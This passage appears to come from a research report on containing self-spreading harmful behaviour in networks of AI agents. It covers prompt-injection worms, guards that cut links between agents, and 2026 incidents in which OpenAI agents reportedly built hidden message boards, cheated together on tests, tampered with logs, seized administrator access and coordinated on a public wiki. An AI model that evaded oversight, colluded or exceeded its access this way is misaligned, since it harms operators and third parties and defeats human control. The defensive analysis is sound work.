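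The researchers did get moderate spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents by combining persuasion with ordinary malicious software. The attack needed persuasion only to get an agent to run the software, which then immediately rewrote the agent's standing instructions. Text filtering therefore needs to be combined with limits on what agents can install.

### Controlling what agents save

In the chain experiment, it also mattered a lot where an agent saved harmful content. Most affected agents added it to their standing instructions, while the rest put it in other files. The table shows what happened in the next meeting for each group.

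| Where the agent saved the content | Share of affected agents | Passed it on successfully | Failed to pass it on | Other agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the content elsewhere often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session. If blocking changes to the standing instructions lowered every agent's rate from 55% to 17%, each affected agent would need to meet about six new agents, instead of two, for the outbreak to grow. The benefit could be smaller, because the agents that saved the content elsewhere may have been less convinced to begin with.

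Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of control on OpenClaw. One option restricted which commands an agent could run. Another, called a sandbox, ran the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded any changes to its settings when the session ended.

| Stage of the attack | No restriction | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved in the agent's settings | 79% | 75% | 0% |
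| Harmful action carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed on to others | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped agents from doing visible harm, but they kept spreading the content almost as often as before. An operator who counted only harmful actions would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. The sandbox stopped all three stages in every trial because the content never reached the agent's permanent settings.

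None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox turned on. With the sandbox on, legitimate changes disappear along with harmful ones. Asking a person to approve each change would keep the useful ones but take time. One OpenClaw user complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and switched to a weaker setting.

A content check can let agents save ordinary notes while blocking planted instructions. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the better version of the memory classifier described earlier wrongly flagged four of 24 lists with legitimate instructions. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate on such lists could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The classifier would make fewer mistakes with ordinary memories, since the researchers chose those 24 lists to be difficult.

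### Checking what agents send

An instruction that copies itself has to reappear in what the agent writes, so a filter can look for it in outgoing text. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) built such a filter for email assistants that automatically store incoming mail and draw on it when drafting replies. The filter looks for outgoing text that closely matches what the assistant has just read. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

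In the example of 10,000 messages, that would mean about 150 false alarms for 10 real ones. People also quote one another's emails for good reasons. Because agents often reword content, the guardrail is most useful for catching text that spreads word for word. Such text is also the most likely to survive many hops, because the content that evolved in *Mind Viruses* tended to require exact copying.

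Operators can also restrict which outside servers an agent may contact. This would block agents from reaching the server that helped spread planted content in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. OpenClaw's default settings let agents fetch pages from any public site, so an operator would have to add such limits.

### Training models to resist

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train future models to resist instructions that copy themselves. GPT-Red, its automated attacker model, had found such instructions in June, while OpenAI was using it to train GPT-5.6. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that models copied the instructions into their own emails and files, but only in simulations. Each published example showed one agent making a copy, not the instructions spreading through a chain of agents.

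OpenAI has now made self-copying one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training. The company expects exposure to such attacks before release to make future models more robust, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). This is a forecast rather than a measured effect on spread.

Earlier results suggest that the gain could be substantial. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection as a model from four months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) identifies that earlier model as GPT-5.5. If adoption between agents fell by the same factor, even an R of 5 would drop below 1. But the test did not measure spread between agents. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, still had an early R of 1.32 in the large runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the researchers had tuned the planted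 content separately for each model.

Training protects every agent that runs the model, including those whose operators never add a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 already behaves as if the warning were always in its instructions. But these agents also share any remaining weakness, and an operator can't fix it without changing models or adding another filter.

Agents will probably remain somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI calls robustness to these attacks a hard, open problem, and Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company believes they may never be fully solved. OpenAI writes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning that they persuade an agent much as a con artist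 persuades a person. Such a message may contain nothing that looks suspicious by itself, so operators also need to limit how much a misled agent can do.

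## Detecting affected agents and cutting their links automatically

An agent-level filter checks one message or agent at a time, so it can miss a pattern that is obvious across a team, such as three agents changing their answers right after receiving messages from the same neighbor. Several research groups have built guards that monitor the whole network and intervene automatically.

### Scoring agents after every round

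Many of these guards build on the design that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced. It treats agents as nodes and messages as edges, and repeats the same steps after each round of discussion:

1. Convert every agent's replies, and the messages on every link, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. Feed these into a graph neural network, a model that judges each node from its own data and its neighbors' data.
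3. Give each agent a probability of being compromised.
4. Cut the outgoing links of the high-risk agents, so that nobody receives their messages in the next round.

Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on networks in which some agents had instructions to spread misinformation. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. In star networks of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, this share rose from 25% before the discussion to 74% after three rounds without G-Safeguard, and to 29% with it.

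The guard therefore kept the team close to its starting level, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already converted some agents by the time the guard finds it.

### Attackers and converted agents

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guard should look for two kinds of affected agent. An attacker is under someone's direct control from the start. A converted agent, which the paper calls "infected", is an ordinary agent that answered correctly before the discussion and wrongly after hearing from others.

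Removing only the attacker is not enough once it has converted other agents, because they keep spreading the behavior. If R is 1.5, one attacker leads to an average of 3.75 converted agents within two rounds of transmission, and cutting the attacker's links leaves those agents connected. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round before applying different defenses. After three rounds, the share of misbehaving agents was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks when the defense dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with converted agents.

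Their guard, INFA-Guard, works in five steps:

1. It describes each agent by its latest reply, the change since its previous reply, and the average of all its replies so far. The change matters because a converted agent's answers shift during the discussion.
2. A graph neural network gives each agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being converted. Different parts of the network handle early and late rounds.
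3. The guard checks whether each apparent conversion has a possible source. A converted agent should have at least one affected neighbor. If it has none, is more than two links from any known attacker, and its probability of being converted is not rising noticeably, the guard treats it as healthy. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbor.
4. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools.
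5. A language model rewrites the replies of converted agents to remove harmful content. Their links stay in place.

The check for a source also shapes the guard's training, through a penalty for every agent that seems converted without an affected neighbor:

P(converted) × (1 − highest P(attacker) among neighbors)² × (1 − highest P(converted) among neighbors)²

For example, suppose an agent's probability of being converted is 0.8. If no neighbor has a probability above 0.1 of being an attacker or of being converted, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbor has a 0.9 probability of being an attacker, the penalty falls below 0.01.

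This rule reduces false alarms, but it works only if the graph includes every route. An agent may pick up a cheat from a shared file when none of the agents that message it are affected. The guard could then dismiss a real case or name an unaffected neighbor as the source. The same could happen with first cases that have no source, such as the agents in Vaid's experiment that cheated while the shared record was still empty.

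### INFA-Guard's results

Zhou and colleagues report two measures after three rounds of discussion among the agents: the share of agents that misbehave or answer wrongly, and how often the team succeeds. A team succeeds when the majority answer is correct or, in tool attacks, when most agents resist. The table shows both measures for GPT-4o-mini agents in randomly linked networks.

| Attack | Agents misbehaving: no defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Team succeeds: no defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
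|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 41.7% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Misleading arguments, exam questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Misleading arguments, math problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Harmful tool output | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 33.3% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

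INFA-Guard had the lowest share of misbehaving agents, or tied for it, in every row, compared with G-Safeguard and five other defenses. But when the agents ran Qwen3-235B-A22B, a defense called AgentSafe, which restricts what agents can access, did better against harmful tool output (0.3% of agents misbehaved, compared with 3.7% under INFA-Guard).

The differences between guards are less certain than the decimals make them look. Most of the team results are multiples of one-sixtieth, so each test probably had about 60 tasks. INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard on commonsense questions would then be five tasks.

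Some of INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard may also come from using a better model to answer the questions. INFA-Guard has GPT-4o rewrite converted agents' replies and tells it to give the correct answer, while G-Safeguard uses no language model. A fair test of the guard's design would give both teams the same help. The better model probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because INFA-Guard also did better on commonsense questions when the agents ran Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much more capable model than GPT-4o-mini. In that test, 13.4% of agents misbehaved with INFA-Guard, compared with 26.3% with G-Safeguard.

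### A second comparison

A rival group, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has since tested both guards in *PropGuard*. Their tests also used GPT-4o-mini agents, randomly linked networks and three rounds. The table compares the shares of misbehaving agents that the two groups found.

| Attack | G-Safeguard, Zhou and colleagues | INFA-Guard, Zhou and colleagues | G-Safeguard, Yan and colleagues | INFA-Guard, Yan and colleagues |
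|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 31.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| Exam questions | 17.5% | 15.0% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Harmful tool output | 13.1% | 2.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| False memories | 18.0% | 6.1% | 18.3% | 12.3% |

INFA-Guard's advantage disappeared on commonsense questions and shrank elsewhere. Against harmful tool output, it left more than eight times as many agents misbehaving as in its developers' own test. Yan and colleagues have a stake in these results because they developed a competing guard, PropGuard, which did best in nearly all their tests. *SAIGuard* (2026) likewise reports that its new guard generally beats two earlier ones, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard.

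These rankings are a poor basis for choosing a guard, since each group found that its own guard was the best. The evidence that this type of guard helps is stronger. In both groups' tests, G-Safeguard reduced the share of misbehaving agents by 39–81% across the four attacks in the table.

### Scoring links as well as agents

If only one of an agent's outgoing links is dangerous, cutting them all removes safe links too. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each link separately. It uses a graph neural network that tracks interactions over time to calculate node risk entropy, which rates the risk at each agent, and edge attack conductivity, which rates how easily an attack can spread along each link.

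TopoSHIELD cuts high-risk links and isolates compromised groups of agents as these risks change. Isolating a group can let its members keep working together while keeping the problem away from other teams, but it leaves healthy members exposed to the affected ones.

Huang and colleagues report that TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58% with GPT-4o while the agents still succeeded at over 90% of tasks. This result can't be compared directly with INFA-Guard's, because it measures toxicity rather than the number of affected agents. An operator with too many links to score closely could start with those that Li and colleagues' method ranks as most important.

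### Adjusting trust instead of cutting links

The trust scores described earlier keep a link open but give a suspect's messages less weight. Abedini and colleagues base them on the Friedkin–Johnsen opinion model, in which each agent combines three things in every round: its initial belief, its current belief and the views of its neighbors. The update is

new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of neighbors' beliefs

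Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief and α is its resistance to changing its current one. Suppose γ is 0.2, α is 0.5, and an agent starts out 90% confident in the right answer. Its only neighbor is a hub whose confidence in that answer is always 0%. After one round, the agent's confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 54%. It eventually settles at 30%. If γ were zero, the agent's confidence would eventually fall to zero, because nothing would pull it back toward its initial belief.

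The model describes real agents quite well. When fitted to the agents' initial beliefs and the first seven rounds of discussion, it explained 77–97% of the variation in beliefs in the last three rounds, depending on the task and the agents' underlying AI model. The agents reported these beliefs themselves, as a probability for each possible answer.

The earlier formula for a complete network shows how much it helps to give a suspect less attention. With the values above and five neighbors, an attacker that gets an equal 20% share of attention has a 29% weight in the others' final beliefs. Reducing its share to 5% lowers that weight to 9%. Cutting its links would reduce the weight to zero, but the other agents would also lose any useful information from the suspect.

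An agent's score is the square of its accuracy on the test questions, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. The system tells recipients to follow the answer with the most trusted support. Another version skips the initial test, starts every agent at 0.5, and updates the scores on a random fifth of the questions.

In all five models tested, an attacker could earn trust during the test and lie afterwards, as described earlier for GPT-5 mini. Even when the system kept updating the scores, such an attacker switched an average of 22% of answers, about as many as an ordinary attacker did with no defense.

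The scores also depend only on the answers agents give before hearing from anyone else. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as converted only if its first answer was right, so a converted agent would keep a good score while spreading the wrong answer. Such scores can identify attackers but not the agents they convert. An operator could fix this by also scoring what agents send after the discussion begins.

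### Weaknesses in the evidence

All of these guards were tested in much simpler conditions than a real network. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight agents and tested it on networks of 20 to 80. In the network of 80, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 23% to 2%. INFA-Guard reduced the share from 17% to 9% in a network of 50. These results suggest that a guard can work on networks larger than those it was trained on, but the tests covered only a few rounds of discussion.

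Most of the tasks also have one correct answer that every agent is trying to find, which makes affected agents easy to label and replace. INFA-Guard can replace an attacker with a copy of any healthy agent because all the agents do the same job. In a team whose agents have different roles, if the attacker were the coordinator, replacing it with a copy of a programmer would leave the team without a coordinator.

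Their training also gave the guards an advantage. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on labeled runs with the same three kinds of attack that they used to test it, and INFA-Guard needs labeled examples too. A cheat that emerges during ordinary work, as in Vaid's experiments, may look nothing like an agent arguing for a wrong answer.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a guard to detect affected agents using only normal discussions, so they need no labeled examples of attacks. They add random noise to the numbers that represent some healthy agents' replies, then train the guard to tell the altered replies from the rest. In use, the guard flags the agents whose replies are least similar to everyone else's.

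This should help with new attacks, but it relies on most of the team being healthy. Suppose six of eight agents have been converted, and similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between groups. The average similarity to the other agents is then 0.73 for a converted agent and 0.39 for a healthy one, so the guard would cut off the two healthy agents. Even early in an outbreak, it could flag a specialist whose work differs from everyone else's. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) examines a related weakness, that such guards depend on harmful messages looking different from harmless ones.

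An attacker who can study the guard may also learn to avoid it. Chu points out that most evaluations use a fixed attack, and that defenses usually do worse when the attacker can test them and adapt. The trust experiments are a clear example.

### When the guard cuts off a healthy agent

A false alarm does more harm here than in a message filter, because it can remove an agent's whole contribution. The guard also makes a new decision every round. If it wrongly flags 2% of healthy agents per round, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 18% chance of cutting off a given healthy coordinator within ten rounds. In a star network, losing the coordinator stops all communication between the other agents.

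Chu found that most published evaluations leave out the false positive rate. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) measures it, along with how often teams complete their tasks. However, it counts a task as complete if the team produces any final output, right or wrong, so a team that has lost its best-informed member could still score well.

Intervening can also make matters worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests with harmful tool output, a larger share of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes (24–29% versus 17–26%). This may be because the guard cut off agents whose messages had been helping the others resist. Operators should therefore test a guard on the models it will protect, including on tasks with no attack.

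INFA-Guard's method of tracing sources could also lead it to replace a healthy agent because of one noisy estimate about a neighbor. The guard keeps a running average of each agent's probability of being converted, giving the newest estimate a weight of 0.3 and the previous average a weight of 0.7. If this average rises by 0.05 for an apparently healthy agent, the guard flags that agent's most suspicious neighbor. The newest estimate only has to be about 17 percentage points above the previous average to trigger this.

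### Repairing the source and replaying the work

Restoring agents can preserve more of the team's work than cutting their links. Yan and colleagues' PropGuard starts from the most suspicious agents and follows messages and earlier states to find a likely path of spread. It identifies whether the problem began with a message, a tool result, a memory entry or the agent itself. It then corrects that source and reruns in order the later steps that depended on it.

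When Yan and colleagues cut links instead of making this repair, teams did worse under all three attacks tested. Success fell from 83% to 77% on commonsense questions, from 97% to 87% with harmful tool output and from 93% to 85% with false memories. The share of misbehaving agents also rose slightly under each attack.

A week of work by hundreds of agents would be much harder to rerun than a short question-and-answer session. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that shared memory and links between agents make a system much harder to roll back. A replay also can't undo anything that has left the system, such as an email or a payment. The longer a guard takes to detect a problem, the more often the only practical choice will be to cut links first and repair later.

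### What to log and when a person should confirm

To judge or reverse an automatic cut, the operator needs a record of the information available to the guard at the time. Besides the read log described earlier, the record should include every agent's score in every round, the threshold, the version of the guard, the messages behind the decision and the exact links it changed. The record should also include each affected agent's unfinished tasks and last known clean state.

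A reviewer should mark each of the guard's cuts as right or wrong, so the operator can tell how often its alarms are false. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the agents the guard left alone, to estimate how many affected agents it misses. It is safest to run a new guard for a while without letting it change anything, and count the healthy agents it would have cut off.

The guard can act alone when a cut is easy to reverse and does little damage, such as holding the outgoing messages of one worker for an hour. A person should confirm before it does any of the following:

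- cuts off a hub or isolates a whole team
- replaces an agent or deletes its memory
- stops an agent partway through something risky, such as a payment or a software update
- reconnects an agent that it had isolated

Waiting for confirmation gives the behavior more time to spread. In the earlier throttling example, isolating agents one at a time kept R below 1 only if each was isolated within about 2.9 hours of becoming affected. If reviewers can't respond that quickly, the guard should hold the suspected agent's messages immediately and let a person decide whether to cut its links permanently. If the suspected agent is a coordinator, a backup that hasn't read the same messages can take over in the meantime.

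The operator should also limit how many agents the guard can isolate without approval. If the guard suddenly flags a fifth of the network, there may be a large outbreak, the guard may have failed, or an attacker may be causing false alarms to shut down healthy agents. A person needs to find out which has happened before the guard cuts any more links.

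## What slowed the spread in the 2026 incidents among deployed agents

The 2026 incidents were far larger and messier than the few rounds of questions and answers on which researchers tested the guards described above. OpenAI agents working on tests and training tasks set up unplanned message boards and used them for days or weeks. During that time, coordinators disappeared, a moderator deleted pages and OpenAI wiped a server. Each of these changes is a rough natural experiment, but they weren't random and several often happened at once.

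### The message board of July 2026

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all drew software from the same internal store, and some began leaving messages for one another there. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message on the main board, and 76 within six. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

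The early growth slowed without any intervention. In the first three hours, the number of agents posting doubled about every half hour. Over the next three, the doubling time rose to nearly six hours. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. An agent only had to find the board to join, so the number of new agents with access to the store may have affected the spread more than how often existing members posted.

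Only a few percent of the launched agents took part, but those that did were easy to recruit. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, participation rose quickly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed a first way in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary agents, because many of the 533 had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat together. Participation also rose among Vaid's agents after a visible success.

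Log tampering spread less well on the board. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed interest in tampering with the logs of their own activity, but only about 7% successfully used the methods that others had shared. Early trials had crashed some of the agents involved.

The difficulty of the tasks seems to have determined which agents joined. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Nobody ran the test without the impossible tasks, but removing them might have prevented more harm than any limit on communication, because fewer agents would have looked for a way to cheat.

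Agents that could work for longer also joined more often. OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its products allow, and found that longer work gave them more chance to explore their surroundings and find the board. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this is the closest the incident comes to a controlled comparison. It suggests that shorter runs could slow the spread by leaving agents less time to find a board and post on it. It doesn't show how short the runs would have to be to bring R below 1.

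The records behind these figures are incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, and agents also passed some files through outside services. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that took some time to notice.

### When the coordinators stopped

One agent became the board's main organizer on July 9, when it sent about 20% of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. By July 11 its share had fallen to about 5%, but traffic on the board peaked that day because other coordinators had taken over. Stopping that agent on July 10 would probably not have ended the outbreak. The theory of hub removal assumes that no other agent replaces the hub, but here others took over while the first was still running.

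At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Activity then fell sharply, so removing hubs appears to have worked.

But many ordinary agents stopped too, leaving fewer to send messages. The attack also hadn't given the agents the information they wanted about how their test was scored. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop to both causes, but they don't know why those agents' runs ended. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

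Comparing the number of messages per remaining agent before and after the exits would help show whether losing the coordinators reduced traffic further. If half the agents left and traffic also halved, losing the coordinators made no additional difference. If traffic fell by much more than half, the comparison couldn't show whether the missing coordinators or the disappointing results were responsible.

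The remaining agents had a new leader by about 07:00 on July 13, some 30 hours after the mass exit. This agent was coordinating work and had begun signing its messages so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents adopted signatures by the end of that day. An effort to take control of the software store also surged. Removing coordinators while leaving the board open might therefore have given OpenAI about a day to respond, if it had been monitoring the agents.

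### Wiping and closing the board

OpenAI had already erased an earlier board, though not as an experiment. OpenAI dates the first message on that board to May 12. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents crashed the store, and on July 6 the company switched to a clean copy, which erased the old messages. OpenAI also removed a shared login and blocked the weakness that agents had used to gain administrator access.

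A new board appeared on July 8, almost 63 hours after the clean copy came online. But much of that delay came from a pause in testing. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 on July 7, only 19 hours before the first message on the new board.

One reason for the quick return is that some of these agents ran a model that had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to collaborate, which probably made them more likely to think of a board. The quarantine procedure described earlier cleans files and memories but can't remove what a model has learned in training, so the developer has to retrain the model or stop using it.

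Agents also kept inventing the same things independently. The agent that started the main July board didn't know that others had been using a different one for about five hours. Two agents separately set up personal mailboxes on the board, hours apart, before the idea caught on. So if an operator closes one board, agents will probably start another, even if none of them remembers the first.

On July 19, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also saw signs that a later group had rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signatures. Most of the original coordinators had stopped a week earlier, so ending their runs had not removed the material that passed the behavior on.

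On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It also blocked ExploitGym and cut the agents' network access, and by July 23 it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. Doing all this at once was sensible in an emergency, but as a result it is impossible to tell whether closing the storage areas alone would have been enough.

### Deletions on the German wiki

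The July board was on OpenAI's own systems, where the company could have stopped everything, but the people who ran DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, had no control over the agents that took it over. The wiki had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Agents then posted about 18,000 messages in six weeks, using 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose the names themselves, so the number of agents is uncertain.

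Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents start posting collections of links |
| June 2 | A moderator notices and cleans up |
| June 16 | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents notice the deletions and make backup copies |
| June 22 | Activity drops to zero |
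| July 1–2 | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |

The cleanup on June 2 didn't keep the agents away. It may have delayed them, since the surge came two weeks later, but the surge could equally have come from a new batch of agents or tasks. There is no similar wiki without a moderator to compare it with.

By mid-June agents were making about 2,000 edits a day, and the moderator had little chance of keeping up. Checking each edit for ten seconds would have taken more than five hours a day. The moderator was also deleting pages in a predictable order while agents could still write new ones, so the agents had time to save copies and tell others where to look. An operator in this position should block editing before deleting anything.

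The stop on June 22 probably had another cause. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that activity ended abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. The Nightingale collective, the research group that uncovered the incident, took this as evidence that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI has confirmed the incident but did not say when it learned of it. A test or training run could also have ended as planned that day.

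If the researchers are right, cutting off the agents at the source worked immediately, after almost three weeks of deletion had not. But agents were back on the wiki nine days later, so the route was still open. According to TechSpot, outsiders didn't discover any of this until late August.

### Other sites

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes activity beyond the German wiki, including close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Volunteers have since traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are small, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

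By these counts, DseWiki was an extreme hub, with over a hundred times as many messages as the other sites with published figures. Closing it early would have removed most of the known traffic. But the search may exaggerate the concentration. One volunteer gave an AI agent the data from the German wiki and had it look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, so it would probably have missed any group of agents that wrote differently.

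It is also unclear whether the deletions drove agents to other sites. Agents edited the chemistry wiki from May to July, during much of the same period, so they were not using it only as a replacement. Testing this would require dated messages from every site, to see whether traffic elsewhere rose after each round of deletions.

In the forum post *Expertium's Shortform*, Expertium argues that if automated monitors keep shutting down boards during training, agents may be pressured to hide messages inside innocent-looking text. This is an argument, not a finding, and Expertium sees reasons not to worry too much yet. Outsiders could read what agents wrote on the German wiki. An operator who closes a board should still check whether the agents have stopped cooperating, not only whether the visible messages have stopped.

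### Limits on two agent platforms

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on a live internal platform, so the starting point of each outbreak is clear. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and had weeks of conversation history. They could post in a forum, send direct messages and trade with one another. The platform already had a 30-minute delay between posts, limits on tool use, and a reputation system that restricted agents with low scores.

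In one test, the researchers messaged a single agent, asking it to reveal private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 calls to language models.

The limits therefore capped the cost of the outbreak but did not protect any of the six agents. The delay between posts didn't help either, because the message traveled directly from agent to agent. Each agent forwarded it to one other, so R was only 1 even though every agent complied. A similar message with instructions to forward it to two agents could have spread exponentially.

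Microsoft Research suggests limiting the number of hops, among other measures, but did not test this. A limit of two hops after the first agent would have stopped the message at three agents, provided the platform could recognize it. In another test, an intermediary rewrote a short request as a friendly questionnaire, with no trace of the original sender. A hop counter that relied on matching text would have restarted at zero. Counting hops reliably would require the origin tags described earlier, which don't depend on wording.

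Another weakness was that the 30-minute delay did not apply to comments. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation in the forum and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. With the delay, that agent would have needed more than two days to write all its comments. A cap of ten comments per agent would have removed at least 98 of the 299, about a third. The cap would not necessarily have reduced the number of agents that took part, since the other 41 wrote fewer than five comments each on average.

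Voting made the pile-on worse, because upvotes made the accusation more visible and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. A system that ranks posts or restricts agents by popularity can promote a harmful claim and penalize the agents that resist it. The test had no comparison without voting, so it's unknown how much smaller the pile-on would have been.

Much less is known about Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Microsoft Research refers to an early agents-only network that attracted tens of thousands of agents within days and quickly filled with spam and scams. That network fits Moltbook's description. Its example shows that harmful posts can accumulate quickly on an open site, but not that they changed what other agents did. Some agents proclaimed their own dominance on Moltbook and met with disagreement. The editing flaw that Reid and colleagues describe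 also makes it hard to tell which posts agents wrote.

Measuring spread on Moltbook would require knowing which agents read each post and how they behaved afterwards. Until someone has that information, the safest conclusion is that agents reading such a site need their own filters, because its operators may not remove harmful posts in time.

### Instructions, warnings and alerts

On Microsoft's platform, some protection spread through the same channels as the attacks. One agent began posting warnings about suspicious content, although it was instructed only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, according to Microsoft Research.

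This suggests that a widely read warning can act as an agent-level filter for many agents at once. But Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much resistance rose. The agents had also faced repeated attacks and discussed them, so they might have become more careful even without the manifesto. An operator could test this by showing the warning to a random half of the agents and then sending all of them the same attack.

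A more capable model may not be enough to slow the spread. A later post by Microsoft contrasts a simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions, with the live platform, where even GPT-5 struggled. The contrast is a reason not to rely on tests of single agents, but because it compares models from different companies, it doesn't show that either one becomes less resistant when it joins a network.

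OpenAI reports a much larger effect from standing instructions. The agents in the July incident ran without the instructions and software controls that the company uses in its products. In a test created afterwards, adding these reduced the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. The experiments were preliminary and measured break-ins, not how many agents would join a board. A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven if agents acted independently, but in July one agent's success drew in hundreds of others.

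OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since agents discussed their plans openly, but an alert helps only if staff act on it. On June 27 a security tool had flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the store.

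The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At the July board's initial growth rate, the number of agents posting would quadruple in that hour.

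## Combining measures, counting their costs and testing the result

OpenAI took its emergency steps of July 20, 2026 all at once, so their effects can't be separated. An operator with more time can plan a combination of measures and test what each one adds.

### Why modest measures can work together

Suppose R is 2.0. A throttle cuts contacts by 30%, a quarantine cuts the share of contacts that carry harmful content by 25%, and a filter cuts adoption by 20%. Together they give

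R = 2.0 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.84

Used alone, the measures would leave R at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. No pair is enough either, since even the throttle and the quarantine together leave it at 1.05. Even with all three in place, R rises to 1.02 and the behavior spreads if each measure falls five percentage points short of its target.

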